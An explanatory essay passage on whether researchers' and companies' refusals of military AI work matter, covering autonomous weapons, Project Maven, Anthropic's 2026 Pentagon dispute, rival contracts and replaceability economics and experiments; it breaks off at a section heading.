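Armies have moved a long way towards autonomous weapons since the pledge. In 2020 the US Army was testing an armed ground robot called Origin in Arizona, according to a photo caption in Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). Countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) both give Ukraine as an example.

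Such statements rarely name a weapon or its maker. In the systems that companies have described, a person usually still chooses the target, or the public description doesn't make clear whether one does. The examples below are American military projects, except for Foundation's robot, which the company is pitching for military use.

| Developer | System | Who chooses the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Neros | Attack drones, 14,000 ordered by the Pentagon | The operator, after which the drone can fly itself to the target |
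| Perennial Autonomy | Attack drones, 8,000 ordered by the Pentagon | Unclear: operators flew them in tests, but the company advertises "autonomous engagement" |
| Auterion | Swarm software, tested in January 2026 | One operator, according to the company |
| Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero | Software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones | Unclear |
| Foundation | A humanlike robot, filmed loading a mortar | Unclear, but its founder envisions autonomous weapons |

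*DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (Washington Technology, 2024) gives the details of the three software awards, and *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) gives the details of the robot.

Auterion's test shows how hard it is to classify these systems from outside. One drone led three others, which destroyed three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit", which sounds like an autonomous weapon. But Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left only the details to the software.

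None of the companies in the table is among the signers Conn named, though she named only a handful of the 160 organisations. Neros and Perennial were both founded in 2023, Perennial by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The researchers' 2018 pledge could not bind people who started companies five years later, and the Pentagon had a billion dollars to spend on their drones.

There is no sign that the pledge left developers short of skilled people. Several of the world's leading AI companies bid in the swarm contest, and the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's bid. The SDI office likewise had a surplus of proposals in 1986. The pledge may have kept some talented researchers out of weapons work, and the weapons may be worse as a result, but that would be very hard to measure.

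In the pledge's defense, people still choose the targets in several of these systems, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all oppose fully autonomous weapons in some form. The pledge may have helped make that position respectable. But armies have their own reasons to keep people involved, since a drone that attacks the wrong side is useless to them. Companies also worry about their reputations and whether their models are reliable enough. Stronger evidence of the pledge's influence would be a company or official citing it as a reason for keeping a person in control.

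### Did the pledge influence the UN talks?

The signers hoped their pledge would encourage governments to reach an international agreement, and support for one has grown. By April 2018, 26 countries had backed some kind of ban. By November 2026, more than 100 wanted a new treaty, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, summarising a report in The Guardian. A month earlier, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had supported a call for negotiations, A News reported.

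The talks moved much more slowly. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a few countries can block what the majority wants. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up additional informal consultations for 2025, partly because progress had been slow. The convention's expert group finished three years of work in September 2026 by agreeing on elements for a possible set of rules.

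Campaigners wanted the convention's members to use those elements immediately. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. On 21 November, governments in Geneva instead adopted the two-year mandate to "develop" an instrument and left the experts to recommend whether it should be binding.

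The members settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

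The decision means governments have started drafting rules, which they had not done when the pledge appeared. Getting the countries with the most advanced weapons to agree will be harder, because they have the least interest in binding themselves. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* argues that the United States and China are both abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare.

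There is very little evidence that the pledge contributed to any of this. The organisers listed 30 countries that supported a ban and described them as acting "independent from this pledge". Yeni Şafak and A News both mentioned the Red Cross in their reports on the Geneva decision, and Yeni Şafak also mentioned campaign groups, but neither mentioned the pledge. News reports leave out a lot, so some diplomats may still have had the pledge in mind. AI researchers did help put the subject on the international agenda, as Belfield argued, but their open letters and expert advice could have done that without anyone promising to refuse work.

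The war in Ukraine is a more obvious reason for governments' growing concern. When the UN and the Red Cross renewed their call for rules in 2026, they warned that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway", PBS reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

Tegmark has also put more emphasis on legislation. In 2018 he praised the signers for adopting a policy that politicians had failed to put into effect. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he praised Anthropic and OpenAI for standing up for meaningful human control, but urged lawmakers to require it by law so that it would not depend on "a company's internal policy".

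## When AI company staff refuse military work, who does it instead?

Another company usually takes on the work, sometimes within days. Google left a Pentagon drone-video programme after a staff revolt in 2018, and other contractors continued it. When Anthropic publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI reached its own agreement the next day. The refusals still had some effect. Google kept a rule against weapons work for more than six years, and the Anthropic dispute probably helped tighten the surveillance limits in OpenAI's contract.

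### The revolt over Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help the military find targets. Google had a small contract, which Wikwiand's *Project Maven* estimates was worth about $9 million. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). They asked Google to cancel the contract at once and adopt a policy against military work, but they didn't promise to stop working themselves. About a dozen people resigned, which Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

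The signers answered the objection that others would do the work. They wrote that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon didn't make the contract "any less risky for Google", Common Dreams (2018) reported. This was an argument about Google's reputation. Google could lose users and recruits over Maven even if the Pentagon could find another supplier and the drone work would continue without it.

Google partly met the demands. It decided not to renew the contract, but did not cancel it. It also published AI principles and promised in them not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The promise was narrower than the policy the signers had wanted, since a company can do a lot of military work without building weapons.

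### Who took over Maven, and did it suffer?

Journalists often name Microsoft and Amazon as Google's replacements on Project Maven. Microsoft started work worth $30 million in 2019 and Amazon started work worth $20 million in 2020, according to DatacenterDynamics, but their link to Maven is an inference. ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit* explains that both companies held subcontracts under ECS Federal, which had also been Google's partner on Maven. Their subcontracts don't mention Maven, but others under the same deals do.

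Wikwiand names Palantir, a data analysis company, as Google's successor. Poulson, who found the Microsoft and Amazon subcontracts, calls it questionable to claim that Palantir "took over" from Google in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, because public records don't make clear what Microsoft and Amazon went on doing. Google may not have had a single successor, since it was one of at least 21 companies involved. ECS Federal had led the AI work since 2017 and stayed on.

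There is no sign that Google's departure delayed the programme as a whole. Tech Inquiry reports that the Pentagon's inspector general counted four Maven contracts, three of them with ECS Federal, and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University between September 2018 and February 2020, so the Pentagon was placing new work within months of Google's decision. Some tasks may have slipped while other engineers learned what Google's had been doing, but that effect would be much smaller than the signers' critics or admirers usually suppose.

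The evidence is poor on whether Google's departure left the Pentagon paying more or using worse software. Microsoft and Amazon together received more than five times what Google's contract was worth, but the programme was growing and their subcontracts may have covered different work. Google was one of the best companies in the world at image recognition, so the Pentagon may have had to use something worse for a year or two. Test results from before and after the handover would settle this, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

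Maven still grew after Google left. According to Poulson, the programme now draws on sources ranging from satellite images to social media. Its main software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, helps military staff identify targets, and American forces used it in the war with Iran. The Pentagon has certified Palantir as the only company that can supply the system, because a competitor would need dozens or even hundreds of extra connections to military data. A sole supplier can usually charge more, so Google's exit arguably raised the Pentagon's costs by removing a competitor. Any increase was probably small, since Google was analysing video and Palantir's advantage comes from connecting databases.

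### How Google came back

In February 2025, Google removed from its website its promise not to build AI for weapons. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes redacted copies of these contracts, which cover work from logistics to "warfighting". Google has also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and made its Gemini models available to 3 million Pentagon staff, according to The Next Web. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

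So the 2018 revolt did withhold something real from the Pentagon, which was Google's willingness to build weapons AI between 2018 and 2025. But Google had made the promise to itself and could drop it by editing a web page. (DeepMind's signature on the 2018 weapons pledge is still on the list.)

Staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026 partly because Google now has more money at stake. The contract it gave up in 2018 was worth $9 million, almost nothing to Google, and the military work now on offer is worth far more. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry have weakened employees' leverage and made it harder for them to organise. She added that Google closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists after the Maven protests. Google can also point out that most of its competitors have accepted the same terms,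 and that the government punished the one that didn't.

The work has also changed since 2018, when an engineer could refuse to work on Maven and keep her job working on something else. The Pentagon now buys Gemini, the same general model Google sells to everyone, so anyone who improves Gemini is improving a military product. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people. To avoid helping the Pentagon, this researcher would have to stop doing most of the job.

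### Have Google's staff threatened to stop working?

Staff have mostly asked Google to refuse the work, as they did in 2018.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| February | More than 100 Google AI employees | The same limits on military use that Anthropic wanted |
| February–March | Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI | That their employers refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight |
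| April | More than 600 Google employees, about 1,000 by May | That Google reject classified military work |
| May | DeepMind staff in two British unions | Union recognition, and a right to refuse work on moral grounds |

Google's AI staff sent their February letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder. Their joint letter with OpenAI staff was titled "We Will Not Be Divided", as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the April letter, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). This is unusual, because senior staff have more to lose. None of these letters contained a promise to stop working.

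Google signed the agreement anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Its only recent withdrawal from military work, when it left the drone-swarm contest on 11 February, came before these letters.

The union drive in London could lead to something stronger. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed the bid, though Fortune (2026) pointed out that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The members want Google to end Israel's and the US military's use of its AI, restore its 2018 promise, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

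Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) that Google had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and had offered mediated talks. The talks went badly. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to order a ballot whose result would bind Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people, and Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that it would happen soon (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

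Even a clear win might not give staff a say over military contracts. DeepMind's managers argue that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. A right to refuse would protect an engineer who objects on grounds of conscience, but it wouldn't commit anyone to refusing, and Google could give her task to a colleague unless many people used the right at once.

The plan closest to a refusal pledge is the "research strike", in which staff would abstain from work likely to improve Gemini significantly. This would get around the problem that Gemini is a general-purpose product, because staff would withhold work on the product itself. In May, DeepMind staff were considering such strikes, according to Computer Weekly, but there is no sign that they have held one.

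A few people have individually stopped working. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, who had worked on routing electricity through power grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the classified agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said afterwards, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Researchers Alex Turner and Andreas Kirsch also resigned, in June and October. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Turner wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal.

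These departures may hurt Google more than the 2018 resignations did. Steinhorn's sources told her that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and that the company worries a lot about losing them. The sources were union supporters, who have an incentive to believe this, but their account is consistent with DeepMind not having laid anyone off in years. So far, the pressure has led Google to reconsider employment terms, but its Pentagon agreement still stands. After Liguori published her contract, which barred her for life from criticising DeepMind, the company began considering changes to that clause for existing staff.

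### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic refused some military work as a company, but much less than Google's protesters wanted. It was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, ruled out two uses.

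- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI could combine records the government already buys legally, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a detailed picture of anyone's life.
- **Fully autonomous weapons.** He thought these might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable.

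The second objection is a judgement about the current state of the technology, so it could stop applying as the technology improves. Signers of the 2018 pledge, by contrast, had promised not to support such weapons even if they worked perfectly.

Anthropic wanted to keep its own model out of two uses, but it wasn't trying to limit the military's supply of AI. Amodei wrote that if the Pentagon dropped the company, Anthropic would help move the work to another provider without disrupting military operations.

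### How the government responded

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. The second threat is also decent evidence that officials did not expect Claude to be easy to replace.

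On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

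Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. She found that the law behind it covered sabotage by an adversary, not a company openly enforcing its contract, and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to decline certain tasks, whatever its motive. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred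 using Claude in a military operation overseas. Amodei had written that Anthropic never objected to particular operations, so the two sides' accounts appear to conflict.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor will now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". If she is right, a company that refuses today could lose every customer that wants to use its product in Pentagon work, whereas Google risked a $9 million contract in 2018. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the administration urged the full court to deny it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation remains in force while the court decides.

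### Who replaced Anthropic, and on what terms?

xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" when the dispute came to a head, and OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will supply its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

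OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI's principles include a flat rule against directing autonomous weapons, but its contract with the Pentagon is weaker, forbidding this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

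| Company | Permitted use | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer) | All lawful uses but two | No fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | OpenAI |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Google, which must adjust them if the government asks |
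| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | Not public |

OpenAI argues that its clause refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording doesn't fix the rules in place under American contract law. OpenAI is better protected by its practical arrangements. It runs the model in its own cloud rather than installing it on weapons, and its own security-cleared staff work alongside the military, so it has some chance of noticing a violation.

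Google's terms look weaker still. Legal experts told Nolan that the company's stated limits don't legally bind the Pentagon. Google can't veto a use, and it must change its safety filters if they block a lawful use the government wants. One expert cautioned that OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so the unpublished parts could undo some of its advantage.

### Did Anthropic's refusal change anything?

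The best evidence that it did is an amendment to OpenAI's contract. On 26 February Amodei complained that the government could buy Americans' personal data and analyse it with AI. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired" personal data. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

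That is very close to one of Anthropic's two demands, and it came four days later. OpenAI was also facing angry staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". But people were angry largely because OpenAI had stepped in where Anthropic refused, so Anthropic seems to deserve a good share of the credit.

Staff at the rival companies helped keep up the pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal. Of these acts, only her resignation withheld labour from OpenAI.

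OpenAI may also have become more willing to push back in private. A draft contract, released after a lawsuit, described models with "minimal refusal rates" for military users. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final version doesn't contain it. The full contract isn't public, and OpenAI might have objected to such a phrase even without a change in its willingness to push back.

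Anthropic's refusal achieved much less on autonomous weapons. The military used to rely on Anthropic, whose contracts excluded them completely, and now relies on several suppliers whose contracts don't. It would be unfair to blame Anthropic, since the Pentagon was demanding the change and would have got it sooner if the company had agreed. But the refusal did not preserve the limit. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer, yet Google signed weaker ones two months later.

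There is no evidence that the Pentagon paid higher prices. It must have spent something on removing Claude from its systems while fighting a war, but it hasn't published the cost. The replacement may also have been hasty. OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready, but that it had since fixed this.

The Pentagon, meanwhile, says it is building its systems to avoid depending on any one AI supplier. It has eight companies on its classified networks, so it could lose the next one that objects with much less trouble than it had in replacing Claude.

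## When does refusing matter if others will take the job?

Refusing is most likely to slow a project when the people who refuse have rare skills and the employer can't quickly train or hire replacements. If many equally good applicants are available, a refusal mostly changes who does the work. A person may still have good reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with stopping the project.

The usual excuse for taking the job is "if I don't do it, someone else will". *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, cites two politicians who used it, Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016. Both argued that if Britain shut down its arms industry, someone else would supply the same arms.

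### Glover's reply to the excuse

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the excuse that someone else will take the job, along with several related ones. He wrote that most people don't take this excuse very seriously when they think about particular cases, but that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to answer. If a scientist's replacement would do exactly the same work, refusing seems to change only who does the work and gets paid for it.

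Bernard Williams had described a harder case two years earlier. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. If he turns it down, it will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal, so his refusal may make things slightly worse.

Glover's best-known example concerns a different excuse, that one person's share of the harm is too small to matter. A hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred baked beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but every bandit can now say he did nobody any noticeable harm. Glover answers that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total, even if no villager would notice one missing bean. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College,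 calls this the principle of divisibility.

The principle applies to the bandits because each one who stays home leaves a hundred beans on the plates. It doesn't apply to a scientist who is certain to be replaced by someone who would do the same work, since her refusal prevents none of it. But replacement is rarely that certain. If ten scientists refuse and the employer finds only eight others, each refusal has removed a fifth of a job on average. The principle then applies, because the excuse that someone else will take the job holds for only eight of the ten jobs.

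Refusing can also influence other scientists. Glover thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", so one scientist's refusal may make it easier for a colleague to refuse. He also took seriously the danger that people would rationalise terrible behaviour by saying that someone else would do it anyway.

Other critics argue that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) gives one version of this objection, that being unfair is bad whether or not it burdens anyone.

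### Replacement as a question about careers

In the 2010s, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money, applied the same reasoning to choosing a career. One example on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She seems to have saved 100 lives, but if she had not taken the job, another surgeon would probably have performed many of those operations.

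The reasoning can also excuse harmful jobs. MacAskill (2014) used it in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* as one of four arguments for taking a lucrative, possibly morally controversial job and giving the money to charity. If someone else would have done the harm anyway, the donations are a net gain. A critic on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog replied that people feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their money but underestimate the harm they do together with colleagues.

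The calculation is also harder than it looks because, as Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a replacement has to come from somewhere. Suppose a physicist refuses a missile defence grant and a colleague drops a project on solar cells to take it. Someone else may then leave a third project to take over the solar cell work. The loss moves along the chain and may end up in civilian science, which the refuser did not want. But the refuser is free to do something better, like Harrison Barrett, who moved from optical computing to medical imaging.

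The careers group 80,000 Hours, which had helped to popularise the argument, later retreated from it. It wrote in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that people need a much more detailed analysis than they usually do to be confident that a job makes little difference because someone else would take it. People who are unusually well suited to a job are probably hard to replace. The group suggested that candidates ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, which is also a good question for anyone deciding whether to sign a pledge.

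### Consequences and complicity

A scientist who is offered weapons work can ask what will happen if she refuses, and whether she is willing to be one of the people who did it. The fact that someone else would take the job is relevant only to the first question. A hired killer is still guilty even if the client would otherwise have hired someone else.

However, replacement does seem to affect how people assign blame. Earlier research found that people judge responsibility partly by what could have happened otherwise. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, build on this by studying how the availability of a replacement affects these judgments. This doesn't show that people are right to judge this way.

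Not wanting to be complicit can be reason enough to sign a pledge, and a pledge made for that reason doesn't fail if the project goes ahead. But signers who also claim that they will stop or slow the project need to show that replacements will be scarce, worse or more expensive.

### How much work does a refusal remove?

A simple model of the labour market gives a rough answer. It needs two numbers, which economists call elasticities:

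- **The supply elasticity, s,** is the percentage by which the amount of labour on offer rises when pay rises by 1%. It is high if many other people could do the work and would come for slightly more money.
- **The demand elasticity, d,** is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by 1%. It is low if they need the work done at almost any price.

Suppose a share f of the people who would have done the work withdraws. Employers raise pay to attract others, and pay settles at a level that is higher by some percentage w. At that level, employers want d × w fewer workers than before. The supply of labour has fallen by f because of the refusal, but has recovered by s × w because of the higher pay. Employment has to fall by the same amount on both sides, so:

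d × w = f − s × w

Solving this for w shows that pay rises by about f/(s + d) and employment falls by about f × d/(s + d). These approximations work best when f is small.

The table shows what happens if 10% of the supply refuses and d is 0.5.

| | Replacements easy to attract (s = 2) | Replacements hard to attract (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in employment | 2% | About 7% |
| Rise in pay | 4% | About 14% |
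| Refusers whom the employer replaces | 8 in 10 | About 3 in 10 |

So the claim that someone else will take the job is mostly true in the first case and mostly false in the second. The employer gets less work in both cases, while its total wage bill rises by about 2% in the first and 6% in the second.

A programme that Congress funds with a fixed sum has to cut staff by about the same percentage as pay rises, so d is 1. The same refusal then reduces employment by about 3% if replacements are easy to attract and 8% if they are hard to attract.

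The supply elasticity usually grows over time. Nobody can become an expert in missile sensors in six months, but universities can train many more experts in six years, particularly if the pay is good, so a refusal is likely to have its largest effect early on. A cosmologist who signs a pledge but would never have worked on missile defence does not count towards f.

A pledge might also reduce the supply of workers by more than the number who sign it. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) models a worker who takes a job only if the pay makes up for the effort, the value of her other options and her moral objection to the work. The strength of that objection depends on how immoral people think the job is and on how much she minds. If a well-known pledge makes a job seem more immoral, people who never signed will want more money to do it.

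There is some evidence that employers pay more to fill jobs people consider immoral. Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were, and compared the ratings with hourly wages from 2010 to 2016. They allowed for differences such as workers' age and experience and the size of the industry. When an industry's perceived immorality was one standard deviation higher, pay was 7% to 15% higher, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. Weapons manufacturing was among the worst-rated industries. But these industries may pay well for other reasons, so we can't attribute the whole gap to workers' scruples.

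### What if applicants are queuing?

The wage model assumes that employers raise pay until they fill their posts. Research funders often instead set the size of their grants and choose the best from far more proposals than they can afford. The SDI office, which received thousands of proposals, was in roughly this position.

Suppose an office receives 3,000 proposals and funds the best 300. Scientists who refused to apply would have sent another 1,000 of the same mixed quality. The office would fund 300 either way, so the refusal doesn't reduce the number of projects.

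Refusing does slightly reduce the quality of the funded projects. The refusers would have written a quarter of the proposals at every level of quality, so about 300 of the best 400 are still available. The weakest funded proposal therefore ranks about 400th in the full pool instead of 300th. About 225 of the funded projects are the same as before, and 75 are replacements from just below the old cut-off.

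The effect of these refusals depends on how value is distributed among the projects. If the proposal ranked 400th is nearly as good as the one ranked 300th, going further down the list for replacements does the office little harm. But the office has also lost two or three of the ten best proposals, and in research a few brilliant projects may produce most of the value.

Refusal does more damage if the best scientists are more likely to refuse. Suppose the refusers would have written 200 of the best 300 proposals, and their other 800 were spread evenly over the rest. To fill its list, the office would have to fund proposals ranked as low as about 555, and two-thirds of its projects would be replacements. In the extreme case, where the refusers would have written all of the best 1,000, the office would fund the proposals ranked 1,001 to 1,300.

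Refusing matters more when the work requires rare skills. If only five people can design a component that a project needs, two or three of them can refuse without stopping it. If all five refuse, the project has to wait until someone else learns the skill or engineers find a workaround. By contrast, more than 3,700 of the 4,000 ordinary applicants would have to refuse before the office ran out of proposals to fund.

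### Do people behave worse when others would do it anyway?

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse with real consequences. An earlier version of the paper, by Falk and Szech (2017), describes how 252 people, mostly students, could either take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or refuse the money and let it live. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been killed, which participants learned only afterwards.)

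When people decided alone whether to take money and let one mouse die, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices, and all eight of a group's mice died if even one person took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of people took it, and every mouse died.

People's choices depended heavily on what they expected the others to do. Of the 17 group members who expected nobody else to take the money, only one took it. But about 18% of those who were certain their choice would make no difference still refused, which suggests that some people care about complicity even then.

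The same thing happened when people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. In a third version, group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices, and 72.1% kept it. Once one person had taken the money, hardly anyone after them refused. If scientists behave similarly, a prominent signer could do a pledge a lot of harm by openly breaking it.

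These groups were an especially bad setting for refusers, because one person could make everyone else's sacrifice useless. Their situation was much like that of a single job that somebody is bound to fill. But in a programme with thousands of posts, each unfilled post can shrink the programme a little.

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments on whether people justify selfish choices by saying that someone else would otherwise make them. Their results are consistent with the idea that this excuse has less influence where people clearly agree that an action is wrong. Pledges may therefore weaken the excuse, since they are partly attempts to create such agreement.

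Ziegler and colleagues found less reason for optimism. They set up markets with five buyers and five sellers, in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could make only one trade, so someone who held back could prevent some harm. In another, anyone could make all the trades, so holding back just left them to others. Trades that brought only tiny profits were attempted by 16% of people in the first market and 83% in the second. People thought trading was about equally inappropriate in both, so they still held the norm in the second market, but most didn't follow it.

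The two findings may be compatible, because a norm might hold when replacement is merely possible but fail when it is obvious. Just mentioning that others might step in may also affect people's choices. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025), a preliminary study of 2,414 Germans, found that people chose more polluting options when they read that someone else might take the plane seat or buy the product if they didn't.

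### Who takes the job instead?

Schneider and colleagues also set up labour markets in the lab. They first gave participants a chance to lie for money at a charity's expense, and classed those who lied as less concerned about morality. Participants then competed for paid jobs. In some markets the job was to give dishonest advice that was likely to cost a client and UNICEF money, while in others it was to give honest advice.

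Among 240 participants, 91% of the less concerned group offered to do the dishonest job, compared with 62% of the others. The dishonest job paid about 1.5 to 3 Swiss francs more per round than the honest job, which paid about 2.9. The gap did not shrink as people gained experience, even though those who refused could see others earning the extra money.

A second experiment, with 354 participants, tests the replacement problem more directly. The harmful job was to spread a false claim about American gun deaths and move donations from a gun safety group to the National Rifle Association. Every job would be filled whatever anyone did, because the researchers used "computer workers" if people asked for too much pay. Anyone who took the harmful job could also pay a little to reduce the harm. Someone who cared only about consequences therefore had a reason to take it.

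Many people stayed out of the harmful work even though refusing prevented nothing. Of the more morally concerned participants, 79% offered to do it, compared with 97% of the less concerned. The aversion to taking part was strong enough to raise the pay for harmful work about half a franc above that of the harmless alternatives.

The experiment also supports the worry in Williams's story about George. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, the more concerned workers paid to improve the outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the less concerned. When conscientious people leave, their replacements may do the work less carefully. Unexpectedly, workers in the harmful job paid to improve the outcome more often than workers in the beneficial one, possibly because they were earning more or wanted to make up for what they were doing.

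### How many AI researchers would refuse?

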